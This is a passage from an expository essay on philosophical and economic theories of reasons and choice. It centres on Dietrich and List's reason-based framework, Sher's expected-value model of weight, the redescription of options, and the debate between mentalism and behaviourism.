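Dancy distinguishes reasons from conditions that disable them, which a ranking of bundles doesn't capture. A promise is normally a reason to do what you promised, but not if someone forced you to make it. Dancy would say that the force disables the reason without being a reason itself. A modeller can represent this example with {promise} > ∅ and {promise, forced} ≡ {forced} ≡ ∅, which shows that the force makes no difference without the promise. But this puts "forced" among the things the agent cares about, as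 though it were another reason. The modeller could instead treat it as a context property that stops the promise from being motivationally salient. This is closer to Dancy's description, although both models predict the same choice.

Brown (2014), in *The composition of reasons*, argues that several reasons combine into one complex reason, whose weight is their combined weight. Brown rejects the atomist view that all reasons reduce to the smallest ones. A ranking of bundles suits this position because it doesn't need to assign a weight to any part of a bundle. Using such a ranking doesn't count against atomism, though, because an additive ranking also ranks bundles.

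### Weight as a change in expected value

The economist Itai Sher (2018), in *Comparative Value and the Weight of Reasons*, developed a different model, which connects the weight of reasons with expected value. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Sher on the weight of reasons*, explains its central idea as measuring a reason by how much learning it would change the case for an act. For acts A and B, let

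EV(A over B) = Σ_s Pr(s) × [V(A in s) − V(B in s)],

where Pr(s) is the probability of state s and V is the value of the outcome. The weight of a reason R for A over B is then

w(R) = EV(A over B, given R) − EV(A over B).

Sher compares two acts instead of considering one by itself because a fact can raise an act's expected value without being a reason to do it. For example, learning that you will win the lottery raises the expected value of getting a coffee, since you will have the coffee and be rich. But it raises the value of staying in your office by the same amount, so the difference between the two doesn't change, and winning the lottery isn't a reason to get a coffee.

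If learning either of two reasons would leave the weight of the other unchanged, their weights add up. Otherwise,

w(R₁ and R₂) = w(R₁) + w(R₂, given R₁).

This is consistent with the jogger example. Suppose the value of running over staying in is 0 in mild, dry weather, −1 when it is only hot, −1 when it is only raining and 1 when it is both. In her climate, these conditions have probabilities of 55%, 20%, 20% and 5%, so the expected value is −0.35. Learning that it is hot lowers this to −0.6, so heat has a weight of −0.25. Learning that it is also raining raises it to 1, so rain has a weight of 1.6 once she knows it is hot.

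Now suppose she moves to a place where all four kinds of weather are equally likely. The expected value of running is −0.25, and learning that it is hot raises it to 0. Heat now has a weight of +0.25, so it has become a reason to run, even though she feels the same as before about running in each kind of weather. This makes sense if a reason is a sign that running will go well, because hot days are now rainy more often, but less sense if the weight is supposed to measure how much heat matters to her.

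Schwarz objects to the role of probability for a related reason. Learning something you were already almost sure of changes very little, so on Sher's definition it can't be a strong reason. Yet the fact that murder is wrong seems to be a strong reason not to commit murder, however sure of it you are. Sher answers that the probabilities are special "deliberative" ones, and that the deliberative probability of murder being wrong is very close to zero. Schwarz finds this baffling, and Sher does seem to choose the probabilities to fit the verdict. Schwarz adds that if weight is to be basic, it would be better to start with comparisons of weight than with exact numbers. Dietrich and List's weighing relation does this for combinations of reasons.

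### When neither bundle outweighs the other

A ranking may also leave some bundles unranked. Someone choosing between teaching, which promotes learning, and banking, which pays well, may think that neither is at least as good as the other. This differs from being indifferent. If teaching and banking were equally good, the same teaching job with an extra week's holiday would be better than banking. If she still can't rank the improved job against banking, the two original jobs weren't equally good.

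Dietrich and List's choice rule requires a bundle at least as good as every other, so it selects neither job. A more permissive rule selects every option whose bundle no available bundle strictly outweighs:

C*(K) = {x ∈ K : there is no y ∈ K with y_K > x_K}.

| Available jobs | At least as good as all others | Not strictly outweighed |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching, banking | none | teaching and banking |
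| Teaching, improved teaching, banking | none | improved teaching and banking |

The permissive rule seems better for describing people, since they do eventually take jobs. It still rules out the ordinary teaching job when the improved one is available. But over a series of choices, it can allow someone to end up with a job that she ranks strictly below the one she started with. For example, it permits her to leave the improved teaching job for banking, then leave banking for the ordinary teaching job. The rule also selects nothing if three bundles outweigh one another in a circle.

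Some philosophers deny that the problem arises. In *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), Ruth Chang argues that bearers of value are never incomparable and that they can compare in more ways than people usually suppose. In *Comparativism* (2016), she defends the view that a rational choice must rest on a comparison between the options. If that is right, the permissive rule may describe what an agent in this position does without showing that the agent has a sufficient basis for it. The 2013 theory avoids the issue by assuming that the agent's preferences are complete.

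### Is this multi-attribute utility theory under another name?

Multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in the 1970s, describes each option by a list of attributes and assigns a utility to the list. In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz calls Dietrich and List's proposal "a rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory, with an added element of flexibility". He likes the older theory, so he doesn't mean this as a dismissal.

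The charge is largely fair when the agent cares about the same properties in every context. Her choices then depend on a fixed ranking of lists of properties, and the older theory also allows attributes to interact. Unlike a utility function, a weighing relation can be incomplete or circular, but most of Dietrich and List's examples don't use this freedom. In a footnote, they cite Keeney and Raiffa for related work not framed in terms of reasons.

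Dietrich and List's theory gains flexibility by letting different properties count at different times. In the health-care example, the weights of access and cost can be (2, 1), (2, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0), depending on which reasons motivate her. They can't be (1, 2), because access always outweighs cost when both reasons motivate her. A theory that let her weights vary freely would allow that reversal, while ordinary multi-attribute utility theory, with fixed weights, would allow only (2, 1). Evidence could count against Dietrich and List's theory if an observer had an independent way to tell which reasons were motivating her.

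Schwarz is not entirely convinced that the flexibility is useful. To explain framing effects, the modeller has to treat two descriptions of the same fact as different properties, so the outcome alone may no longer determine which properties an option has. Relational properties can explain choices that depend on the menu without the flexibility, as they do for Pauline. The best argument for the flexibility is therefore cases like William's, in which someone seems to stop caring about something.

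Schwarz also questions whether the selected properties are really reasons. Suppose you prefer coffee to tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A modeller could say that you care only about the colour of the cup and still predict your choice. Serving the coffee in a blue cup would expose the mistake, but Schwarz argues that the theory gives no informative account of what it takes for a property to be selected. He suggests defining selected properties as the agent's reasons for her preferences, but then the theory can't also explain what a reason is.

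Even this definition would leave out some reasons. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, but you probably don't care about rain for its own sake. You care about staying dry, and rain means an umbrella will help. Schwarz concludes that "reason" has two roles. It can refer to something that ultimately matters to the agent, which is what Dietrich and List model, or to a fact suggesting that an option will promote what matters, which is what Sher models.

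This distinction gives an atomist a reply to the example of heat and rain. Perhaps the jogger cares only about being comfortable, and the weather matters because it affects that. Then {comfortable} > ∅ explains her choices, and there is no interaction to account for. But interactions don't always disappear when the modeller looks for more basic reasons. The professor may care about both the reform and proper procedure for their own sake, and still think that a breach of procedure removes the case for the reform.

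### Degrees and uncertainty

Multi-attribute utility theory represents differences of degree more easily than Dietrich and List's yes-or-no properties do, because its attributes can be quantities such as price or distance.

Dietrich and List show how yes-or-no properties can represent amounts in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The properties have the form "player i gets m", and the weight of a bundle is the sum of the amounts in it. A self-interested player cares only about properties that mention her own payoff, while an other-regarding player cares about both players' payoffs.

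| Other player | Self-interested: cooperate or defect | Other-regarding: cooperate or defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 2 or **3** | **4** or 3 |
| Defects | 0 or **1** | **3** or 2 |

Both players use the same weighing relation, but the self-interested one always defects and the other-regarding one always cooperates. These predictions depend mostly on the formula for adding payoffs. Without it, a list of yes-or-no properties wouldn't show that 2 lies between 1 and 3, so the modeller couldn't predict how a player would respond to a payoff of 2.5.

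Lexicographic weighing also works differently when properties come in degrees. If the student always prefers the closer flat and uses rent only to break ties, she will prefer a flat that is one metre closer, however much more it costs. When distance and rent can both vary continuously, no numerical utility function can represent this ranking, although weights of 4, 2 and 1 were enough for her yes-or-no properties.

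The choice rule in Dietrich and List's 2016 framework contains no probabilities, but their 2013 theory has an extension to uncertain prospects. They assume that, for each set of motivating reasons, the agent maximises expected utility, and they extend the two axioms to prospects. If every possible combination of reasons is exactly the combination that some option has, there is a function W that gives each combination a numerical weight. The utility of an option x is then

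u_M(x) = W({R ∈ M : R is true of x}),

and the agent prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility.

When outcomes are uncertain, a person's preferences can show how much more one reason weighs than another. Suppose the person in the health-care example can either have cheap care for certain or support a reform that will give everyone access or achieve nothing. If access has a weight of 2 and cost a weight of 1, she will support the reform when its chance of success is above 50%. If the weights are 100 and 1, a chance above 1% is enough. The zero point and the unit of W are arbitrary, but the ratios between differences in weight are not.

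The extension can also handle Schwarz's umbrella example. Learning that it is raining raises the probability that you will get wet without an umbrella, which changes the expected weight of leaving it at home. Your preference changes because your beliefs change, while the weight of staying dry remains the same.

Because the extension assumes expected utility, it can't explain a disjunction effect in someone whose motivating reasons stay the same. A student who would buy the Hawaiian holiday if she knew she had passed her exam, and also if she knew she had failed, should buy it when she doesn't know the result. If she doesn't buy it, the extension can explain her choice only if not knowing changes what motivates her, which is close to Tversky and Shafir's own explanation.

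## What the theory rules out, and whether redescribing options would do as well

A modeller who uses reasons structures can explain a changed choice in several ways. The agent may have stopped caring about something, an option may have gained or lost a relational property, or the agent's ranking of bundles may be odd. This flexibility raises the question of whether the theory rules out any choices. Dietrich and List prove which choices their 2016 theory can explain, and the result depends on P, the set of properties that the modeller allows as possible influences on the agent.

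### Three axioms

The axioms below are conditions on choices, unlike the two axioms of the 2013 theory, which concern preferences. As before, P(x, K) is the bundle of all properties in P that option x has in context K, including any the agent ignores.

**Axiom 1.** Within a context, the agent treats options with the same properties alike. For every context K and all x, y ∈ K,

if P(x, K) = P(y, K), then x ∈ C(K) if and only if y ∈ C(K).

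**Axiom 2.** If two contexts offer the same bundles, the agent chooses the same bundles in both. For all contexts K and K′,

if {P(x, K) : x ∈ K} = {P(x, K′) : x ∈ K′}, then {P(x, K) : x ∈ C(K)} = {P(x, K′) : x ∈ C(K′)}.

For the next axiom, a bundle is on offer in K if some available option has it, and the agent chooses the bundle if she chooses such an option. S ≿_C T means that she chooses S in some context where T is on offer.

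**Axiom 3.** If S is on offer in K, and S ≿_C T for every bundle T on offer in K, then the agent chooses S in K.

This is Revelation Coherence, the condition in Richter's theorem, applied to bundles instead of options. It implies Axiom 2. If two contexts offer the same bundles, any bundle the agent chooses in one stands in ≿_C to every bundle offered in the other, so she must choose it there too.

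Dietrich and List prove that choices have a reason-based explanation, relative to P, if and only if they satisfy Axioms 1 and 3. To see why reason-based choices must satisfy the axioms, suppose a reasons structure (M, ≥) generates the choices, and x is an option in K with P(x, K) ≿_C P(y, K) for every y in K.

1. Take any y in K. In some context K′, the agent chose an option with the bundle P(x, K) while an option with the bundle P(y, K) was available.
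2. Bundles include context properties, so K and K′ have the same context properties. The condition on M then guarantees that she cares about the same properties in both.
3. She therefore saw those two options in K′ exactly as she sees x and y in K. Since she chose the first, x_K ≥ y_K.
4. This holds for every y in K, so she chooses x from K.

Axiom 3 follows immediately. Axiom 1 also follows, because if she chooses one of two options with the same bundle, the other also satisfies the supposition.

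For the other direction, assume that the agent cares about every property in P in every context, and use ≿_C as her ranking of bundles. If she chooses x from K, then by definition x's bundle ranks at least as high as every bundle on offer. Conversely, if x's bundle ranks that high, Axiom 3 implies that she chooses the bundle, and Axiom 1 implies that she chooses every option with that bundle, including x.

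Few people care about every property a modeller can list, so this structure often describes people's psychology poorly. But it shows how close the theorem is to Richter's. A reason-based explanation exists exactly when one fixed ranking fits the choices after each option is replaced with its full bundle of properties.

The polite guest shows what Axiom 3 adds to Axiom 2. Suppose P contains only the sizes of the slices. Her two plates offer different bundles, so Axiom 2 doesn't constrain her choices. But she chooses {medium} when {small} is also available on the plate with the large slice, so Axiom 3 requires her to choose {medium} from the plate without the large slice, and she doesn't.

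### Pauline described by size alone

Polite Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind. The first basket below holds two small apples and a big banana, and the second holds one small apple and a big banana.

| Properties in P | Basket | Bundles on offer | Bundle chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes | Two apples | {small}, {big} | {small} |
| Sizes | One apple | {small}, {big} | {big} |
| Sizes and "polite" | Two apples | {small, polite}, {big} | {small, polite} |
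| Sizes and "polite" | One apple | {small}, {big} | {big} |

If P contains only sizes, both baskets offer the same bundles but Pauline chooses differently from them, which violates Axiom 2. A different ranking or salience function wouldn't help, because no property in P distinguishes the baskets. Adding "polite" to P removes the violation, because the baskets then offer different bundles.

The larger set of properties still rules out some choices. Suppose someone replaced the two small apples with two small oranges, and Pauline then took the banana. This basket also offers {small, polite} and {big}, so she would violate Axiom 2 again. To explain this choice, the modeller would have to add another property, such as "orange".

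The two original baskets show how much each choice of P rules out. An agent can choose any one fruit or be happy with several, so there are 7 possible choices from the first basket and 3 from the second, which makes 21 patterns in all. If P contains only the sizes, just 3 patterns satisfy the axioms: the agent chooses small fruit both times, chooses big fruit both times, or is indifferent both times. If "polite" is added to P, 9 patterns do. Dietrich and List (2013) make the general point in *Reason-Based Rationalization* that a smaller set of properties can explain fewer patterns of choice.

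A particular reasons structure is much easier to refute than the claim that some structure fits. The structure for Bonnie, who always wants the largest fruit, fails the first time she takes a small apple over a big one. Refuting the broader claim requires choices that violate Axiom 1 or Axiom 3 relative to a stated P. A modeller can compare hypotheses this way, for instance by testing whether a car buyer's choices fit any structure based on colour, then any based on status, then any based on speed and price.

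### Properties that can explain anything

If P is large enough, all 21 patterns pass. Dietrich and List show this with maximally specific properties, each of which belongs to a single option in a single context:

P_(x,K): "the option is x and the context is K".

If the agent cares about all of these properties in every context, and ranks {P_(x,K)} at least as high as {P_(y,K)} whenever she chooses x from K and y is also available, this structure reproduces her choices whatever they are. One could even use it to defend the diner who switched from apple pie to brownies on hearing about the crème caramel, by claiming that he likes "brownies from a menu with crème caramel" better than "apple pie from a menu with crème caramel". That is no more informative than saying that he chose brownies because he preferred them.

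Less exotic properties can weaken the theory nearly as much. If P includes a context property for each exact date and time, choices made at different times never share a bundle. Axioms 2 and 3 then no longer connect any two choices, and only Axiom 1 still restricts them.

Dietrich and List reply that the classical theory becomes empty in the same way if the modeller describes the options finely enough. The modeller can replace every option x in context K with the pair (x, K), so that "brownies" becomes "brownies from this menu". Each new option appears in only one context, so no choice can conflict with any other, and some ranking always fits. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had made the same argument, and concluded that consistency conditions are no longer interesting once nobody can violate them.

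Both theories therefore need an auxiliary hypothesis, one about properties and the other about options. Dietrich and List compare this with physics. When Mercury's orbit departed from Newton's predictions, the mathematician Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and postulated an unseen planet, Vulcan. The comparison is fair, but it also exposes a problem with maximally specific properties. Astronomers could test Le Verrier's hypothesis by looking for Vulcan, whereas the diner's special liking for brownies from that menu has no consequences outside the choice it was introduced to explain.

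The reply shows that the reason-based theory is no worse off than the classical one, but it doesn't settle which properties to allow. Dietrich and List want properties that could plausibly make a psychological difference, which excludes whether a yoghurt's label has an odd number of letters. The axioms suggest that the properties should also recur, so that what someone does in one context limits what she can do in another. "Polite" passes this test because many baskets contain fruit that isn't the last of its kind, whereas the exact time fails because it never recurs. Recurrence isn't enough, since labels with an odd number of letters recur too.

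### Putting the procedure into the option

If the classical theory can also be adjusted by describing options more finely, perhaps it can do everything the reason-based theory does. The professor who votes for a university reform only if the proper procedures were followed is a good test. The reform and its consequences are the same either way, so no ranking of "reform" and "no reform" fits both her votes. A utility theorist could respond as follows:

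1. The classical theory requires an agent to take the option she ranks highest. It leaves the modeller free to decide how to describe the options.
2. A good description of an option includes whatever matters to the agent.
3. Procedure matters to the professor. She therefore never faces a bare choice between reform and no reform, only a choice between "reform after proper procedure" and "no reform after proper procedure", or between "reform after a breach" and "no reform after a breach".
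4. A single utility function fits her votes. For example, these four options could have utilities of 3, 2, 0 and 1, in that order.
5. The modeller can add any other relevant feature to the options in the same way, so a separate theory of properties and salience is unnecessary.

Philosophers who try to restate every moral theory as a ranking of outcomes make a similar move.

Dietrich and List consider a version of this objection in which the modeller defines each option as the bundle of properties the agent cares about, and they give three replies. First, modellers don't know in advance how an agent will perceive the options, and can at most infer it from her choices. Second, an agent may see the same option through different properties in different contexts, so her perception belongs in the explanation of her choices, not in the description of what needs explaining. Third, some properties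 are relational. A slice of cake may be the largest on one plate but not on another, and a modeller who therefore treats it as two different slices loses the ordinary sense in which it is the same slice.

These are good reasons not to build an agent's perceptions into her options, but the utility theorist doesn't have to do that. She can describe each option by its full bundle, P(x, K), which she knows once she has settled on P. She can also keep the option's name in the description, so it's still clear that both plates hold the same slice. The theorem's proof shows that a fixed ranking of these full bundles fits any choices that a reasons structure fits. So the three replies don't refute the objection as a claim about which choices the classical theory can accommodate.

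The utility function is also less informative than it looks. Each of the professor's four options appears in only one of her two votes, so the votes could not have conflicted. No vote could show whether she ranks "no reform after proper procedure" above "no reform after a breach", because she never gets to choose between a past with a breach and one without.

A reasons structure with the properties "reform" and "breach" is in the same position, since the two contexts share no bundles. Either model becomes testable once there are more votes. If, after another breach, the professor votes for a second reform that has the same relevant properties, her vote refutes both models.

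### Which differences may count

In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), Richard Bradley largely endorses redescribing options to protect expected utility theory from counterexamples, according to Mongin and Baccelli's *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (2020). But defenders of redescription need to limit its use, or they could explain away any counterexample.

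The philosopher John Broome proposed that a modeller should treat two outcomes as distinct when a difference between them would justify a preference, and as the same outcome otherwise. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) briefly reviews this principle and two others. It seems rational to care whether a university broke its own rules, so the professor's four options are distinct. In the disease problem, it isn't rational to prefer 200 out of 600 people being saved to 400 of them dying, so both descriptions describe the same outcome, and people who switch programmes when the wording changes do violate the theory.

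Baccelli and Mongin point out that "rational" is ambiguous here. It could mean only that the agent's choices are coherent, given that she cares about procedure, or it could mean that she is justified in caring about procedure. Under the second meaning, the modeller has to defend university rules before describing anyone's vote. They think decision theory is mostly concerned with the first meaning.

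James Dreier raised a different problem. A professor who votes against the reform after a breach might not care about the breach, and might have pressed the wrong button. Broome's principle permits a description on which her votes make sense, but that description doesn't explain why she voted as she did, so the apparent violation may be real. Dreier's principle distinguishes outcomes only if the agent actually has a preference between them. A related principle, drawn from Philip Pettit's work, distinguishes them if they differ in properties that the agent desires or wants to avoid.

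Baccelli and Mongin prefer the version based on actual preferences, but admit that these can be hard to find out. Asking the agent works in simple cases like the polite guest's. They allow Broome's principle as a substitute when asking isn't practical.

Which principle is better depends on the purpose. Judging whether the professor voted sensibly requires knowing what could justify her vote, while explaining the vote requires knowing what moved her. Dietrich and List's salience function, M, is a hypothesis about what moved her.

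### Refined options

Bhattacharyya and colleagues developed redescription into a general method that avoids putting the whole menu into every option. For each option x, the modeller decides which menus make a relevant difference to choosing it. Write

(x, A) ~ₓ (x, B)

if choosing x from menu A and choosing x from menu B don't differ in any feature that the agent's criteria refer to. A refined option is x together with the group of menus that are equivalent in this sense.

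In Pauline's case, an apple from a basket with other apples and the same apple from a basket without them are different refined options. Her choices between the small apples and the big banana then fit a ranking with "apple, not the last" first, "banana, the last" second and "apple, the last" third.

If the modeller treats all menus as equivalent, the method reduces to the classical theory, and if the modeller treats no two as equivalent, any set of choices fits some ranking. The interesting cases lie in between, but the method takes the equivalences as given. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept that Sen's main point therefore still holds, because nobody can choose the right equivalences without knowing what the agent is trying to do.

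A ranking of refined options can describe people whom stricter models exclude. In Bossert and Suzumura's model, the agent never takes an option that a norm forbids. Bhattacharyya and colleagues imagine a guest who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years. He might take the last mango from the tray, although he would leave the last pear. The ranking can represent him by placing "mango, the last" near the top.

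The same freedom limits prediction, because the equivalence relation compares an option only with itself in different contexts. The method does not connect the last apple with the last pear, so a modeller who has seen Pauline leave both has no basis for predicting what she will do with the last orange. A property such as "polite" applies to all three fruits. A utility theorist could use the same property in her descriptions, but she would then be borrowing the part of the reason-based theory that makes the prediction possible.

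### When redescription fails

Baccelli and Mongin object to redescription in general because it often saves an axiom only trivially, is often incomplete, and ignores existing decision theory on the same subject. They think a defender should develop each redescription into a proper theory and check whether the axiom and the counterexample both survive.

Baccelli and Mongin's charge of triviality concerns the contraction property, which requires that an agent who chooses an option from a set also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it. The polite guest violates this property. If her options include what she leaves for the next person, neither plate's options are a subset of the other's, so the property doesn't apply. They want a successful defence to show that the property *requires* her second choice, given her first. They argue that even Bossert and Suzumura's theory of norms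 doesn't do this, because the medium slice isn't permissible on the smaller plate.

But one redescription they mention does achieve it. If we call the slices "largest", "second largest" and "smallest", the plate with two slices offers just "largest" and "second largest", which are a subset of the three options on the other plate. The guest takes the second largest from three, so the contraction property requires her to take the second largest from two, and she does. This works because the redescribed options recur from one plate to the next.

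The Allais paradox is a harder case. An agent draws one of 100 numbered balls and receives the amount shown, in millions of francs. She first chooses between A and B, then between C and D.

| Gamble | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Maurice Allais thought it reasonable to choose A over B and then D over C. Both options in a pair pay the same amount on balls 12–100. That amount is 100 in the first pair and 0 in the second, and the pairs are otherwise identical. By the sure-thing principle, changing a payment that both options share shouldn't affect the choice between them, so someone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

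A popular redescription separates "0 with regret", which B pays on ball 11, from "0 without regret", which D pays. Baccelli and Mongin object that it leaves out other regrets, since someone who takes A and draws ball 5 will regret missing 500. Standard theories of regret compare what the two gambles pay on the same ball. On that comparison, both choices involve the same possible regrets, so regret gives the agent no reason to switch.

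Disappointment comes from comparing a payment with what the same gamble could have paid on other balls. Suppose an agent values a gamble at its average payment, minus the average of ten times the square root of any shortfall below that average payment. A then scores 100 and B about 82, while C scores about −19 and D about −14. The agent makes both of Allais's choices, but she thereby violates the sure-thing principle. Neither feeling explains the choices while preserving the principle.

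Schwarz, replying to Baccelli and Mongin, would keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and look for constraints on the utility function. He accepts that defining utility only over material goods and revising the rule may be more convenient for some purposes. He regrets that people call both projects "decision theory", and much of the disagreement about redescription seems to come from this shared name.

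### What a utility function leaves out

A utility function over options as people ordinarily describe them can't fit Pauline's choices or the professor's, but one over full bundles can. Such a function fails only for choices that go in a circle, which Axiom 3 sometimes allows but no assignment of numbers can reproduce. This is a minor advantage for the reason-based theory, because the classical theory also allows circles if it uses a preference relation instead of a utility function.

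Utility theory does better when an option's description stays the same but the agent learns something about it. In another of Sen's examples, a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but goes home when he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine. The offer changes her beliefs about him. A utility theorist can treat "tea" as an uncertain prospect whose probabilities depend on the menu, without supposing that her values have changed. Dietrich and List's 2016 choice rule has no probabilities, so it can represent her reaction only by adding a property such as "cocaine on offer".

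A utility theorist who accepts Broome's principle can judge people irrational if they switch programmes in the disease problem because of its framing, but she can't explain their choices as maximising utility. If she instead treats the wording as part of the options, she can fit their choices but loses her grounds for criticising them. Dietrich and List can explain the choices without treating them as rational, though they need a separate account of rationality to say what is wrong with them.

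No utility function over full bundles can show whether an agent ignored a consideration or found it outweighed by others. Weak-willed William takes the last banana when there is chocolate in the basket. A utility function can rank taking the banana above politely taking an apple whenever chocolate is on offer, but that ranking fits his choice whether he forgot his manners or decided that chocolate excuses greed. To distinguish the two, a modeller would have to add a salience function that specifies what William notices in each context. The difference matters because reminding him that it's the last banana should help only if he forgot his manners.

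## Finding an agent's reasons and predicting new choices

Inferring an agent's reasons from choices alone is difficult because the same choices usually fit several reasons structures. Suppose a dinner guest chooses several times from baskets holding one apple and one banana, and always takes the bigger fruit. She might be Bonnie, who cares only about size, or Pauline, who avoids taking the last fruit of its kind. Each fruit in these baskets is the last of its kind, so Pauline has no polite option and takes the bigger one too.

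More observations would distinguish Bonnie from Pauline. From a basket with two small apples and a big banana, Bonnie would take the banana and Pauline an apple. In the classical theory, if a preference relation fits someone's choices, an observer can work out what it is by seeing her choose from every pair of options and from each option alone. But Dietrich and List prove that different reasons structures can predict the same choices in every context, so observing choices can't always identify an agent's reasons structure.

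### Two explanations of Coco

Coco is happy with any fruit until there is chocolate in the basket, and then he takes one of the largest. One explanation is that his concerns vary: he cares about size when there is chocolate and about nothing when there isn't. Another is that his concerns are fixed. He always cares about "big", "medium", "small" and "chocolate-offering", and his ranking of bundles is

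{big} ≡ {medium} ≡ {small}, and

{big, chocolate-offering} > {medium, chocolate-offering} > {small, chocolate-offering}.

The table shows how he sees a small apple and a big banana, with and without a small chocolate-covered pear.

| Basket | His concerns | Apple | Banana | Pear | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pear | Vary | ∅ | ∅ | | either |
| No pear | Fixed | {small} | {big} | | either |
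| Pear | Vary | {small} | {big} | {small} | banana |
| Pear | Fixed | {small, chocolate-offering} | {big, chocolate-offering} | {small, chocolate-offering} | banana |

Dietrich and List prove that every context-variant structure induces the same choices as some context-invariant one. The proof gives a method for constructing it:

1. Let the agent care, in every context, about each property that she cared about in any context of the original structure. Let her also care about every context property in P.
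2. The bundles of any two options in a context K now include K's context properties.
3. Contexts with the same context properties must have the same salient properties. So a bundle's context properties determine M(K), the set of properties that she originally cared about in K.
4. To compare two bundles with the same context properties, ignore everything outside M(K) and compare what is left using the original ranking.

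In each context, the new structure ranks the options as the original did, so the choices are the same. The framework could therefore explain just as many choices if it didn't allow context-variance.

The same is not true of context-relatedness. Suppose Pauline is offered two small apples and a small banana. She takes an apple and refuses the banana, although "small" is the only option property in P that any of them has. Letting her concerns vary between baskets can't explain this, because she treats the fruits differently within a single basket. With this set of properties, any explanation of her choice must include the relational property "polite". Coco's choices, by contrast, show only that he has at least one of the two kinds of context-dependence.

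Choices alone therefore can't establish the psychological difference between caring about different things and caring about the same things in a different way. An experiment can rule out one context-invariant explanation, but not all of them. Suppose someone seals the chocolate-covered pear in a box so that Coco can't smell it. If the smell makes him hungry, he should go back to taking any fruit. If he ranks bigger fruit higher whenever chocolate is on offer, he should still take the banana. But to describe this experiment, the modeller has to add "smell of chocolate" to P. If Coco goes back to taking any fruit, a new context-invariant explanation will fit that result too, by ranking bigger fruit higher only in bundles that include the smell.

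### Choosing between explanations

Dietrich and List suggest three kinds of criteria for choosing between structures that fit the same choices. One is to count a property as salient only if it observably affects what the agent chooses, and to derive the ranking systematically from her choices. They call a property "revealed motivationally salient" in a context if adding it to one of two bundles, or removing it, can stop the agent from choosing a bundle she would otherwise have chosen. The comparison must use contexts with the same context properties.

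For example, Pauline takes a big banana when the alternative is one small apple, but not when it is two small apples, which have the property "polite". Her choices therefore reveal that "polite" is motivationally salient for her. Bonnie takes the banana both times, so her choices don't reveal this.

This test requires a wide range of contexts. An experimenter can't remove "small" from an apple without giving it another size, so the test can't isolate that property. The general idea behind the test still supports the explanation in which Coco's concerns vary, because size makes no difference to his choices when there is no chocolate.

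The modeller can also use evidence other than choices, such as what people say about their decisions or how their brains respond to a property. Dietrich and List suggest that people may know more about what they care about than about what made them care. Coco could probably tell you that he wanted a big fruit, but he might not realise that the smell of chocolate was the cause. If so, his answers are a better guide to which properties are salient than to which features of the context affect salience. Simonson's recordings of students thinking aloud are also verbal evidence, and are more useful than explanations given afterwards.

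The remaining criterion is parsimony. A good structure has few salient properties, keeps them as constant as possible across contexts, and ranks as few bundles as possible. These aims can conflict. A structure that lets Coco's concerns vary has at most three salient properties at a time and ranks four bundles, including the empty one. A structure that keeps his concerns fixed has four salient properties and ranks six bundles. Dietrich and List acknowledge the trade-off but give no rule for resolving it.

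Parsimony isn't enough to identify an agent's reasons, as an example from Schwarz's *Dietrich and List on reasons* shows. In it, you choose coffee in a red cup over tea in a blue one because of the coffee's taste. A structure in which you care only about the taste of coffee and one in which you care only about red cups are equally simple and fit the same choices.

An observer could tell the two explanations apart if the café served the coffee in a white cup or offered you hot water in a red one. But if the café never changes its cups, the observer has to rely on other evidence, such as what you say when asked.

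Dietrich and List argue that psychological accuracy matters for prediction, whether or not it matters for its own sake. An explanation that fits past choices by coincidence is more likely to fail in a new context. For example, the cup-colour explanation would fail if the café bought new cups.

These methods help an observer identify the salient properties, but they don't explain what makes a property salient. Defining salient properties as the ones the agent attends to seems too broad, because you might notice a bright red cup without caring about its colour. Schwarz adds that if we instead define them as the agent's reasons, it isn't clear what attention has to do with salience.

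Dietrich and List could answer that a property is salient if it helps produce the agent's preference, whether or not she notices it. This would distinguish the taste of the coffee from the colour of the cup. But the answer assumes that preferences are something more than choices, which many economists deny.

### Are preferences anything more than patterns of choice?

Behaviourists in economics hold that preferences and beliefs are just convenient ways to describe what people do, while mentalists hold that they are real states of mind. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) defend mentalism, mainly against Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 2008 case for what they called "mindless economics". According to Dietrich and List, Gul and Pesendorfer claimed that choices are the only evidence economists should use, and that two theories with the same implications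 for choice are the same theory. On that view, the two explanations of Coco are the same explanation, so there is no question of which is correct.

Dietrich and List reply that what a theory is about can go beyond the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. A science can also gain new kinds of evidence, as happened when microscopes improved. An economist could accept that choices are the only admissible evidence and still think that they are evidence of something else. The phrase "revealed preference" suggests that choices reveal a preference.

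Their main argument has three premises:

1. The best theories of economic decisions attribute preferences or beliefs to people, in the form of rankings, utility functions or probabilities.
2. In any normal science, we should provisionally accept that what the best theories posit is real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories. This is why we accept that there are electrons.
3. Economics is a normal science.

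They conclude that we should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real. They add that if a state plays the role of a preference by motivating what someone does, it is at least likely to be a mental state. This is a modest form of functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of the role it plays.

The second premise is the most questionable. Scientists don't believe in everything their models contain, and Dietrich and List accept that a theory can simplify or idealise mental states and that some features of a model may not correspond to anything. If a utility function fits someone's choices between gambles, so does the same function with every value doubled and ten added, and most economists would say there is no fact about which function is that person's. A behaviourist could likewise say there is no fact about which of the two reasons structures is Coco's.

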